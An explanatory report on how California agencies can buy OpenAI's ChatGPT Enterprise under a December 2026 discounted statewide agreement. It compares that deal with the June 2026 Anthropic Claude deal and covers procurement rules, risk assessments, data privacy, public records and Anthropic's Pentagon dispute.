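# OpenAI's discounted ChatGPT agreement with California, and the Anthropic deal before it

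## How California buys AI tools for its agencies

OpenAI announced a statewide agreement with California on December 4, 2026, in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. The agreement lets state and local agencies use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations, with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that California had made a half-price deal in the summer for Claude, the assistant made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI in November.

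### Assistants, seats and tokens

ChatGPT and Claude are generative AI (GenAI) tools that produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. An office worker can type an instruction in ordinary language, attach a document, and get back a summary, a draft letter, a translation or a spreadsheet formula. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) lists similar uses for Claude: drafting and summarizing documents, analyzing information, and automating routine administrative work. Somebody has to check the output because it can be wrong even when it reads smoothly.

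Anyone can open a personal ChatGPT account and paste in whatever they like. In an organization's version, the employer's administrators control who has an account and which features are on, and the vendor accepts limits on what it may do with the data. When OpenAI set out its terms for US governments in September 2026, it stated that ChatGPT Enterprise does not use business data, whether inputs or outputs, to train or improve its models. That commitment is a large part of what a department with confidential files is paying for.

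Vendors charge for these tools in more than one way. A platform fee is a fixed monthly charge per user. A usage charge grows with the amount of work the model does, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often only part of a word. An agency pays the same platform fee for an employee who asks for one summary a month as for one who works with the assistant all day, but the first employee adds almost nothing to the usage charge. Anthropic's discount for California applies to the price per seat, meaning per user. Agencies can also use a model without a chat window, through an API, which is a connection that lets their own software send work to the model. A county's mail system, for example, could have the model sort every incoming letter before a clerk opens it.

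### Prices without purchases

A statewide agreement sets prices and terms in advance, and each agency then decides whether to order. The state does not guarantee the vendor any sales. OpenAI's agreement has no minimum number of seats or minimum spending, so a city that never orders owes nothing. Agencies avoid having to negotiate prices themselves, and the vendor can reach several thousand possible customers more quickly.

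The California Department of Technology (CDT) negotiates these agreements and writes the rules for state technology purchases. CDT is part of the administration of Governor Gavin Newsom, who directs its departments by executive order and whose office announced the Anthropic agreement. Voters elect the attorney general separately, and the attorney general answers to neither CDT nor the governor and can sue a company while CDT is signing a contract with it. The agreement and the lawsuit came from different parts of the state government, and neither office was reversing the other.

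The governor's authority also determines who must follow CDT's rules. CDT's *Terms of Service for Poppy*, a contract for the state's own assistant, separates "Executive Branch State Entities", which are under his direct authority, from state bodies that are not, including public colleges and universities. Counties, cities and districts are local government agencies. All three groups can buy under the statewide contracts, but CDT requires only the executive branch to follow its full risk assessment procedure.

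### What agencies could buy before 2026

California's policy on generative AI began with Executive Order N-12-23, which Newsom signed on September 6, 2023, to have state government adopt the technology and study its risks. In May 2024 the state agreed to pay five vendors $1 each to test generative AI on problems such as traffic congestion, inspections of health care facilities and access to services in other languages, according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). The vendors used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology was therefore part of state trials at least two years before either company had a statewide agreement.

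CDT's standing rules, *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025), took effect on February 20, 2025. They required a risk assessment for GenAI purchases, staff training, and an inventory of high-risk systems for annual reporting to the legislature.

By that summer, a department could get an AI assistant in several ways, which CDT described in *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025). It could add the tool to an existing cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. A department already on Microsoft's Azure, for example, could buy OpenAI's models there. It could also use the Private Cloud Marketplace, an online storefront that CDT had opened at the end of June. Products there needed no further state paperwork, but few GenAI tools were available yet. A department could instead sign directly with a vendor or reseller,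 which required the full risk assessment and the regular procurement process, or use the Software Licensing Program, which carried some GenAI products from Google, Microsoft and Adobe. In the same notice, CDT outlined two simpler options, a set of central contracts from which departments could buy with only a purchase order and a digital assistant run by the state itself.

The assistant became Poppy, named after the state flower. CDT built it so that employees can use models from several companies on one platform and compare their answers side by side. Its pilot began on September 29, 2025. CDT's launch notice, *Poppy* (2026), reports more than 2,700 pilot users in over 70 departments, while the State of California's *Poppy* page reports more than 2,800 in 67. Either way, the average was about 40 users per department.

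Poppy opened to all state departments on July 1, 2026. CDT's June alert, *Poppy* (2026), lists a price of $8 per user per month or a flat monthly fee of $7,500 to $50,000 per department. The lowest flat fee equals the price of about 940 individual subscriptions. Both plans include a set amount of processing, and heavier use costs extra. The terms of service prohibit staff from entering criminal justice records, payment card data, federal tax information, health records or sensitive personal information. CDT keeps prompts and answers for 90 days and does not train models on them. The ordering agency is responsible for checking what Poppy produces. StateScoop's *Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant* described a tool for state staff alone, but the terms now name local agencies as possible customers.

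A department considering ChatGPT or Claude can already compare them with Poppy, a state product that runs on commercial models. Since September, departments have also been able to get their own separate copy of Poppy and choose which models their staff see, as CDT announced in *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available* (2026).

### Negotiating the SITeS contracts

The central contracts, called Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS), took longer. Newsom authorized them in 2025 through Executive Order N-30-25, "Establishing an Efficient and Effective Government". CDT says the order directs it to simplify technology purchases, expand shared contracts that lower costs across the state, and create a marketplace for GenAI tools.

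On December 12, 2025, CDT published invitation to negotiate number 37485, a kind of procurement in which the state collects proposals and then bargains over them. CDT wanted "prenegotiated discounts" on bundles built around business needs such as data security or operational efficiency, whereas traditional contracts price products individually. The description, preserved in BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025), refers to the selected "Proposer(s)", so CDT had left room for more than one winner. According to Starbridge (2025), a company that tracks government tenders, vendors had to meet requirements on security and on where they store data, and to show that other customers had used their product. The expected term was three years, with two options to extend by a year.

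Proposals were originally due on January 20, 2026, but CDT repeatedly postponed the deadline, eventually by ten weeks to March 31, according to the log in BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025). CDT issued the first extension on December 29 and replaced that addendum four days later. On January 6 it restored an attachment on "productive use" to its original wording. It extended the dates again on January 20 and January 28. On February 2 it published answers to vendors' questions, revised the technical requirements and moved the dates again. The only reason CDT gave for several of these extensions was "for time", but the late changes to the technical requirements suggest that it was still deciding what it wanted to buy.

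The contracts opened on June 29, 2026, when CDT told departments in *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) that they could buy "low-risk general office productivity solutions" directly. Newsom announced the Anthropic agreement the same day. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), his office's release, calls Claude the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies through the SITeS portal.

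Two companies, Anthropic and now OpenAI, are known to hold such contracts. As of November 25, CDT's *Newsroom* had announced no SITeS vendor except Anthropic, but a company could hold a contract without a press release, since CDT posts the contracts themselves on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website. The evidence that OpenAI's contract is part of SITeS is slightly indirect. *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CDT completed the agreement on December 1 and that it runs through SITeS. Consistent with that report, *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's post, directs agencies to a state listing for OpenAI and to Form 20A, which CDT prescribes for SITeS orders. It is not public whether OpenAI answered the original invitation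 and then negotiated for eight months, or came in later.

### Placing an order

To buy ChatGPT Enterprise, a state department's purchasing staff start with the vendor's SITeS contract and its user instructions, which are on Cal eProcure or the website of CDT's procurement office. CDT tells them to read both documents before doing anything else.

The department then assesses the risk of its planned use of the tool and rates it low, moderate or high. The full form is CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), numbered SIMM 5305-F in the state's information management manual. On it, officials name the vendor, product, model and license tier, describe the work process the tool will enter, and list their safeguards. They then rate the harm that would follow if the system leaked, corrupted or lost its data (on a federal scale called FIPS 199), the type of data, and the use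 itself. The highest of the three ratings is the overall rating, so a use with low potential harm that involves confidential data is high risk.

In October 2025, CDT introduced a shorter form, SIMM 150, for ordinary office work (*New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms and GenAI Risk Assessment*, 2025). Officials tick pre-filled categories such as summarization, grammar correction or spreadsheet formulas, and record the safeguards for each. The department's chief information officer and information security officer both sign the form.

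What happens to the completed form depends on the rating. CDT laid out the paths in *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*:

| Buyer and rating | Form | Who reviews it | When the buyer may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, low risk | SIMM 150 or 5305-F | The department keeps it for possible audits and does not send it to CDT | Once the form is complete |
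| Executive branch, moderate risk | SIMM 5305-F | CDT, which may ask for a consultation | After CDT's review and recommendations |
| Executive branch, high risk | SIMM 5305-F | CDT, with a mandatory consultation | After CDT's review and recommendations |
| Other state bodies and local agencies | None required; CDT encourages an internal assessment | The agency itself | When it chooses |

The instructions printed on both forms in 2025 tell departments to send them to CDT at every risk level, and so does the State of California's *How to do a risk assessment*. The more recent SITeS procedure overrides this for low-risk SITeS orders, with the instruction "Do NOT submit". This saves time, but a department that rates its own use too low can buy the tool without anyone at CDT having seen the form. CDT reserves the right to audit low ratings, though an audit would come after the purchase.

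After the assessment, the department asks the vendor for a quote and fills in Form 20A, the state's order request for telecommunications and information technology. State bodies submit the form through the intake system of CDT's procurement office, while local agencies email it to CDT's contract administrator. In 2025, CDT reminded state departments to coordinate with their labor relations staff before bringing in such tools, because unions may have a right to notice or bargaining.

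### Two invented requests

To see how well the ratings sort real work, suppose first that a transportation department wants an assistant to summarize memos about paving standards. The information is public, an engineer will compare each summary with the original, and no decision about any person depends on it. Both forms give summarization tools as an example of low risk, and the short form, CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), lists "executive summaries of internal non-sensitive reports". The department ticks the low-risk box, files the form and orders the assistant.

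Any personal information in the memos makes the use high risk, though, and the full form's list of personal information begins with an individual's first name or initial and last name. Read literally, the list would make a memo with a "From" line high risk. Officials presumably read it less literally, but that requires judgment that the form does not describe, on a document that CDT will not normally see. The short form also requires departments to limit the tool to groups of employees who do not handle confidential or personal data. If the same group will use the same product for such data, the department has to complete the full form.

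A department that wants the assistant to help decide claims for income assistance cannot use the short form, which excludes automated decision systems and anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare. The full form lists "service eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance" as an example of moderate risk, but a real claim contains a name, an address and financial details, any of which raises the rating to high. The department must send CDT the form and go through a consultation before it can proceed. It would also need extra contract terms, because the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* requires special provisions when the assessment and CDT's consultation indicate moderate or high risk. CDT describes the SITeS contracts as "tailored for low-risk" uses, and its procedure does not make clear whether a department could use one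 for benefit claims even after a favorable review.

The design separates these two cases well but is less clear about the cases in between. The rating table lists chatbots that give employees process advice as moderate risk, yet the short form for low-risk work has a category for "Conversational GenAI (e.g., Chatbots)" that includes explaining policy. Tools that write code and chatbots that answer the public are also rated moderate. The rating for public chatbots matters for OpenAI's agreement because, by Faisal's account, the agreement also covers the API, which government programmers would use to build AI into public services.

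The weakest point is the last row of the table. A county that sends in the benefits request does not have to fill in either form. It must obey the law, including privacy law, but CDT only encourages it to assess the risk. California counties handle applications for food and cash aid, so some of the most consequential uses of these tools could be by buyers that don't have to assess the risk.

### The order of March 2026

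Newsom moved to require more of AI vendors on March 30, 2026, one day before proposals for the SITeS contracts were due. *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave CDT and the Department of General Services 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies that want to do business with the state would "attest to and explain" their policies against the misuse of their technology. The order lists illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance.

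These were instructions to officials and put no duty on any vendor. Under the order, the certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting if existing procurement law allows. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest in its ambition" in *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026). Akin Gump, another law firm, pointed out in *Executive Order N-5-26* that the order is forward-looking and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

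The 120 days ended on July 28. California made its agreement with Anthropic on June 29, a month earlier, so no certification from this process was in force at the time. The recommendations were not yet due either, but in a release that day the governor's office credited the March order with having "strengthened civil rights and privacy in California's procurement of AI technology". The Anthropic agreement did carry out a different part of the order, an instruction to give state employees access to vetted GenAI tools within the same 120 days.

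It is less certain whether vendor certifications applied to OpenAI's agreement, which came more than four months after the July deadline. Most likely none was in force on December 4, although the state could have written similar promises into OpenAI's contract without publicizing them. Newsom's office has publicized other results of the order, including AskCA, an AI tool for residents, which it presented in September as delivering on the order in *Government, made easier* (2026). CDT's newsroom shows no comparable announcement about vendor certifications between the July deadline and late November. The February 2025 policies, with their risk assessments and standard contract terms, applied to both agreements.

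Newsom's order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal decision to label a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, CDT and the Department of General Services must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from that company. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) reported that the federal government was treating Anthropic as such a risk when California signed with it. Newsom also asked for recommendations on excluding contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Even if the state had adopted such a rule by December, the attorney general's suit would not have triggered it against OpenAI, because the suit was only a few weeks old and no court had ruled on its accusations.

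## OpenAI's agreement with California, December 2026

Most of the known terms of OpenAI's agreement come from the company's announcement of December 4, and two come from a single press report.

| Term | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy | State and local agencies in California | OpenAI |
| Platform fee | None | OpenAI |
| Usage charge | 50% off | OpenAI |
| Minimum purchase | No minimum number of seats or spending | Newsroom America |
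| Date completed | December 1, 2026 | Faisal |
| API | Covered | Faisal |
| End date | Not announced | |
| Excluded products | Not announced | |

Free accounts matter most where many people use the assistant a little. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), which set out the company's offer to governments across the country, gives the standard platform fee as $15 per user per month. Without the fee, a city could open accounts for 300 employees and pay only for what they use. Faisal points out that a small city or a rural county office can also begin with a single project. But the whole bill now depends on usage, which a manager can't know in advance and a few heavy users can push up quickly. In September, OpenAI promised governments usage estimates and spend controls, which an agency would do well to set up before it opens accounts widely.

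The 50% discount applies to a list price that OpenAI sets. Unless the contract freezes or caps that price, the company could raise it and still honor the agreement. An agency can check the contract for such a clause or ask about it when requesting a quote.

OpenAI had offered these prices to every state, local and tribal government in the country from October 1, and California state departments could already buy ChatGPT through other contracts in 2025. The December agreement adds another way to buy at the discounted price. In October, a county that wanted the national offer had to buy it under its own purchasing rules. Now it can request a quote under terms that CDT has negotiated and submit the state's order form. OpenAI has scheduled a webinar for agencies on December 10.

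### Dates and products

Newsroom America mentions a California listing for OpenAI, and the contract should be on Cal eProcure with the other SITeS contracts. The contract should clarify what the announcement and press reports leave open, and agencies should rely on it wherever those sources differ from it.

Faisal, writing for the technology news site Paktechstan, gives December 1 as the completion date but does not say where it comes from. The date is plausible, since it was the Tuesday before OpenAI's Friday announcement. If it is right, CDT completed the contract 15 days after the attorney general sued the company.

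Nobody has reported an end date for the agreement. OpenAI's national offer runs until December 31, 2028. In its original invitation to vendors, CDT planned three-year contracts with two optional one-year extensions. On those terms, an agreement completed on December 1, 2026 would run to the end of November 2029, or to 2031 with both extensions, so it could outlast the national discount by eleven months or more. A department planning a three-year project needs to know whether OpenAI has promised California the discount for the whole term or only until the national offer ends.

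It is also unclear how much API access the agreement includes, if any. Faisal includes the API, while Newsroom America and Constantin describe only ChatGPT Enterprise. API access would be an odd fit for SITeS. When CDT explained its purchasing options in 2025, it described productivity tools such as ChatGPT and Claude as off-the-shelf software with limited customization, and contrasted them with custom-built systems, which are what programmers use an API to build. CDT may now interpret the purpose of SITeS more broadly, or the contract may allow API access only for internal office work. Even if the API is included, the half price may not apply to it.

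The agreement covers only the organizational version of ChatGPT, so an employee's personal subscription doesn't get the discount or the data protections. OpenAI's national offer also includes Daybreak, a program that provides models for cyber defenders. The more basic tier is half price, and the advanced tier, for tasks such as vulnerability research, is full commercial price. Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal mentions Daybreak as part of the California agreement. A California agency might still get it under the national offer, but a SITeS order may not cover it.

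### What OpenAI and the state have said

OpenAI presents the agreement as a way to free up employees' time, saying ChatGPT can help them review complex documents, manage budgets and do routine administrative work. It suggests this "could mean faster processing of government applications" for residents, as well as easier access to information about public programs. Felipe Millon, who leads the company's state and local government work, says cheaper access will help "make taxpayer dollars go further". The announcement's examples of governments already using ChatGPT come from Minnesota and North Carolina.

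Some of these benefits would require going beyond the low-risk office work that SITeS is meant for. Using ChatGPT to shorten a public notice is well within that limit. But processing applications for permits or public benefits usually involves personal information, which makes the use high risk and, for a state department, subject to CDT's review. Case management, which Faisal lists among the intended uses, raises the same problem. An agency could still speed up applications indirectly, for instance by using ChatGPT to rewrite confusing instructions so that fewer people make mistakes on the form.

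The state has said far less about this agreement than about the one with Anthropic. When Governor Newsom announced the Anthropic agreement in June, his office named departments that were already using Claude, and CDT published its own release nine days later. As of December 5, Newsom's office does not appear to have published anything similar about the OpenAI agreement. Faisal writes that OpenAI and CDT announced it together, but Constantin attributes the news to OpenAI alone, and neither quotes a California official.

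The lawsuit may explain the governor's silence, since a joint appearance with OpenAI would have been awkward 18 days after the state's attorney general sued the company. The agreement may also have seemed less newsworthy than the Anthropic deal. Claude was the first AI assistant in the SITeS portal, so its announcement also launched the portal, while OpenAI was only adding a second vendor's product. OpenAI's terms also largely repeat an offer the company had already made to every other state, which leaves the governor less to take credit for.

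CDT's earlier statements about SITeS presumably also apply to OpenAI. In July, CDT's director, Chris Given, said the department was using the state's purchasing power to get departments new tools "fast and for the best price", CDT reported. State officials also stressed then that Claude would assist public employees, not replace them, but they do not appear to have repeated that assurance for ChatGPT.

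### Who can see an agency's prompts

A prompt can reveal more than the document attached to it. An official who asks for help with a disciplinary letter, or for the weak points in the state's negotiating position, gives the vendor's system information that the agency may never have written down elsewhere. The main protection OpenAI advertises is a commitment not to train its models on such data. According to Faisal, agencies also get encryption and administrative oversight.

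The training commitment prevents a future model from reproducing an agency's confidential text for somebody else. It doesn't determine how long OpenAI stores a conversation or who may read it. In its September terms, OpenAI says only that organizations keep "the protections associated with the eligible services they choose", so an agency has to check the terms for each product it orders.

OpenAI's general privacy terms for business customers give some idea of what to expect, though California may have negotiated stricter ones. As of 2025, an Enterprise customer's administrators decided how long to keep conversations. OpenAI removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Authorized OpenAI employees could view conversations to resolve incidents, recover a conversation with the user's permission, or comply with the law. Administrators could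 also get copies of their employees' conversations for compliance purposes, so if anyone reads a state worker's prompts, it is most likely to be someone in the worker's own department.

Privacy critics can fairly object that none of this stops a break-in at the vendor or a court order for its records, and that it is safest not to send the information at all. The California Department of Technology (CDT) largely agrees, at least for the low-risk uses SITeS is meant for. KQED's *Newsom seeks to harness AI tools for public services and infrastructure* reported during the state's 2024 trials that officials called the tools low risk because they did not interact with confidential data or personal information. CDT's *Technology Letter 25-01* explains that the department later revised its risk assessment form and added sections on safeguards and types of data.

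This answer depends on people following the rules. A department can promise on a form that its staff will keep personal information out of ChatGPT, but an employee can still paste in a complaint letter with the sender's name and medical history. Software can detect and block such text, but CDT's procedure for SITeS purchases does not require it. Counties and cities can also set looser rules for their own staff.

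If someone misuses the data, California's options depend on the contract. The California Department of General Services' *IT General Provisions Cloud* (2025), the state's standard terms for cloud services, defines a data breach broadly, as any access, loss, use or disclosure of state data by an unauthorized party, or in violation of the contract or the law. Under that definition, OpenAI would commit a data breach if it trained a model on state data after promising in the contract not to, even if no outsider saw the data. It is not known whether OpenAI's contract includes these terms. OpenAI does not always sign on the customer's terms, since the California State University's separate ChatGPT contract uses the company's own form, the "OpenAI Services Agreement".

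### Prompts as public records

The California Public Records Act gives anyone the right to inspect the records of state and local agencies, with exceptions. A public record is any writing, in any form, about the public's business that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. The act has no exception for records made with AI assistants. A prompt that a city employee types for work fits the definition, and so does the model's answer once the employee uses it or the city keeps it.

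Suppose a city planner asks ChatGPT to draft a report recommending against a new apartment building, and tells it to play down a favorable traffic study. A resident who suspects this requests the planner's prompts. The city normally has ten days to decide whether it has records it must release. It might argue that the conversation is a preliminary draft, but the act exempts such drafts only if the agency does not ordinarily keep them and the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. A conversation that shows how an official steered a public report would be hard to withhold as a draft. Other exemptions protect personal privacy and legal advice, so the city might black out parts of the conversation and release the rest.

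The resident may get nothing, however, if the city's administrators have set conversations to be deleted after 30 days. The Public Records Act requires agencies to disclose the records they have, but other laws determine how long they must keep them. California cities generally may not destroy records less than two years old, but many treat routine emails and drafts as exempt. In 2019 the legislature passed a bill requiring agencies to keep emails for at least two years, but Newsom vetoed it, citing the cost. The same dispute applies to AI conversations, and it matters more there because they can record the reasoning behind a decision in more detail than most emails do.

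CDT has given SITeS buyers little specific guidance on whether prompts are records or how long to keep them. In its procedure, CDT tells buyers to comply with applicable laws and the state's administrative manuals but doesn't address either question. For Poppy, CDT set a 90-day retention period for everyone. Unless the ChatGPT Enterprise contract sets a period, each agency will probably have to choose its own. It should do so before staff start work, because it can't recover conversations that have already expired.

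Records advocates also have a reason to welcome the agreement. Employees without an official account may use personal ones, where the agency cannot search their conversations or prevent deletions. In *City of San José v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court ruled that emails and texts about public business can be public records even when officials keep them on personal accounts. The same reasoning would probably apply to a personal ChatGPT account, but the agency would depend on the employee to find and hand over the conversations. In an Enterprise workspace, the agency's administrators can search for them. California law bars agencies from letting another party control the disclosure of public records, so OpenAI could not block a release.

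### How much agencies will buy

The agreement sets the discount and how agencies can buy ChatGPT, but not how many agencies will order, what they will use it for or how much they will spend. Faisal reports that neither side has disclosed a total value or an expected number of users. The agreement requires no minimum purchase, so there may be no total to disclose. CDT could publish an estimate or a spending limit, but a reliable figure will only emerge as agencies order and receive their bills.

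The state's experience so far suggests a modest start. More than 2,700 employees took part in the Poppy pilot, by CDT's count, and the department says it has trained more than 3,600 state employees in generative AI since 2024, according to Faisal. Both numbers are small for a state with hundreds of thousands of employees. The number of ChatGPT accounts could still grow quickly, because most people know ChatGPT better than Poppy and opening an account is free. But agencies can also keep unused accounts without paying for them, so the number of accounts will be a poor measure of success. The total usage charge, broken down by department, would be a better measure.

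CDT receives every SITeS order form, so it will at least know which agencies order and what they ask for. The orders are public records, and a reporter or legislator could request them in a few months to gauge early demand, but agencies' actual bills may differ substantially from what they expected when they ordered.

California has been vague about the cost of its AI projects before. In April 2025, Newsom announced contracts for AI projects with companies including Accenture and Deloitte. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, had just called his timeline hasty. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported the office's concern that the state did not yet have the projects' full scope and cost. That concern is weaker for an agreement that commits the state to no spending, but it would apply again if many departments each made small orders and nobody tracked the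 total.

### The next governor

Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, a month after OpenAI's announcement. His departure will not by itself end the agreement, because the contract is with the state and CDT's authority to buy technology comes from statute. His executive orders on AI also remain in force until a later governor rescinds or replaces them.

The new governor can change course by appointing a new director of CDT, rewriting the orders that led to SITeS, or telling executive branch departments not to buy. California's standard technology contracts usually let the state end them for its own convenience, and OpenAI's may well include such a clause. Cities and counties decide for themselves whether to order, but they could no longer order through this contract if the state ended it.

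Newsom's successor could also lose interest. Newsom has pushed departments to adopt these tools, and his March 2026 order committed the state to expanding its use of generative AI, according to his office's release, reprinted by California Newswire. Because no agency has to buy anything, the agreement depends more on the governor's encouragement than a contract with guaranteed spending would. With the webinar on December 10 and the holidays soon after, few agencies will have ordered before Newsom leaves office. Departments under the next governor, and local officials who don't answer to the governor, will make most of the decisions about whether and how to use ChatGPT under the agreement.

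## Anthropic's agreement with California, June 2026

Governor Newsom announced California's agreement with Anthropic on June 29, 2026, five months before OpenAI announced its own. State agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price per seat. The governor's office said Anthropic would also train state employees for free and have its developers advise agencies on technical problems and workflows. On July 8, CDT confirmed that local governments would also get the free training and support.

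Claude was the first AI assistant in SITeS, but state departments had already used it. The Next Web described that earlier use as "a patchwork of individual agency experiments".

CDT's director, Chris Given, wants those existing customers to move to the new contract. "A lot of departments are going to switch their usage to this contract," he told Politico, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude*. Early orders will therefore be hard to interpret, because a department that moves 200 existing Claude accounts to SITeS will look like a new customer in CDT's records even if nobody there is new to Claude.

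### What the half price covers

Anthropic charges organizations by the seat and by usage. Newsom's office said the discount applies to the price per seat, while CDT referred more loosely to buying Claude "at a 50% discount". Neither mentioned the usage charge. If Anthropic discounts only the seats, a department whose full-price bill is half seats and half usage would save 25% overall. A department could find out whether usage is discounted by asking for a quote that lists the two charges separately.

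Neither office gave an end date. If Anthropic's contract follows the terms CDT originally planned, the discount would last until mid-2029, or mid-2031 with the two optional extensions. The contract should show whether it follows those terms and when the discount ends.

It is also unclear from the announcements how many hours of free training Anthropic will provide, or whether a city that buys five seats will get as much help as a department that buys 5,000. Training matters because an untrained official can waste time or trust a wrong answer. In a PYMNTS survey of hourly workers earning up to $25 an hour, nearly 60% said they had not been trained on their employer's new technology, though those workers are only loosely comparable to state office staff. The Anthropic developers who advise agencies on workflows know the product well, but their employer earns more when agencies use it more,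 so an agency should have someone of its own who can say that a task doesn't need AI.

*California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) points out that the state did not publish an estimate of costs or savings. An estimate would have been difficult without guaranteed orders, but CDT could have published the list price, the discounted price and the number of Claude seats departments already had.

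Some cities already have other AI assistants. Smart Cities Dive reported that San Francisco agreed with Microsoft in the summer of 2025 to give city employees Copilot Chat, and that San José works with several AI companies. These cities would have to decide whether Claude is enough of an improvement to justify paying for another tool. Counties may be more interested in specialized uses. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* reports that Anthropic and the nonprofit Code for America began developing a Claude-based tool in May 2026 to help caseworkers interpret federal food aid rules. County employees do that work in California, but the state has not said whether counties could buy such a tool under the agreement.

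### Uses that began before the agreement

Newsom's office listed five ways the state was already using Claude but gave no results for any of them, and neither did CDT in July.

The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude to improve customer service and shorten waits. Claude might help employees find the right rule, or it might answer drivers' questions directly, which would go beyond the low-risk work that SITeS covers. Waiting times are easy to measure, but they also depend on staffing, appointments and how many people renew online, so a fair test would compare offices that use Claude with similar offices that do not.

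The Department of Health Care Services runs California's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes. Newsom's office calls the department the largest Medicaid agency in the country, so saving even a few minutes per case would save a lot of time overall. But the only description of how the department uses Claude is "internal workflows", which could mean anything from summarizing policy memos to reviewing patients' files, which would be a high-risk use.

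CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use two Anthropic products, Claude Security and Claude Code, to scan the state's software for security flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them. This is the most specific of the five descriptions, and the results would be easy to count. The two agencies could publish how many real flaws they found and how quickly they fixed them, without giving attackers details of the flaws that remain. The work may not depend on the discount. In June, Anthropic started a $15 million program that gives state and local governments Claude credits for cyber defense, and StateScoop reported that California and Texas were the first states to join.

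The state also used Claude to "facilitate" Engaged California, a platform that Newsom announced in 2025 to give residents more of a say in policymaking. Officials have not explained what Claude did there. If it sorted residents' comments by theme, for example, it could have left out an unusual but well-argued view, and the commenter would have had no way of knowing. Staff could check for this by sorting a sample by hand and comparing the results.

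Accounts differ on Claude's role in Poppy, the state's own assistant. Newsom's office said the state used Claude in developing Poppy, which might only mean that programmers used it to write code. Maxwell and Smart Cities Dive reported that Claude helps run the assistant. CDT says employees in the Poppy pilot "reported time savings on high-volume tasks", but gives no figure. Even with a figure, it would be hard to know how much Claude contributed, because Poppy uses models from several companies.

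Other governments have also published little. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development found "limited publicly available documentation" of how state and local governments had fared with AI permitting systems, according to Smart Cities Dive. The DMV and the health department had a head start on the agencies that bought Claude after June, so their experience would be especially useful to those agencies.

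### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

While California was negotiating with Anthropic, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company barred national security customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

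Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI instead.

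The label lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Newsday reported that the label effectively barred Anthropic from competing for certain military contracts and subcontracts. The label does not stop the DMV from using Claude to draft letters. A university laboratory with a Pentagon contract might count as a contractor, so it would have to be more careful about using Claude.

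Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and the results so far conflict. In March, a federal court in California temporarily blocked one of the designations. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. In August, a judge in San Francisco ruled that designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August ruling.

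The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude.

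On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on the court's reversal of pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

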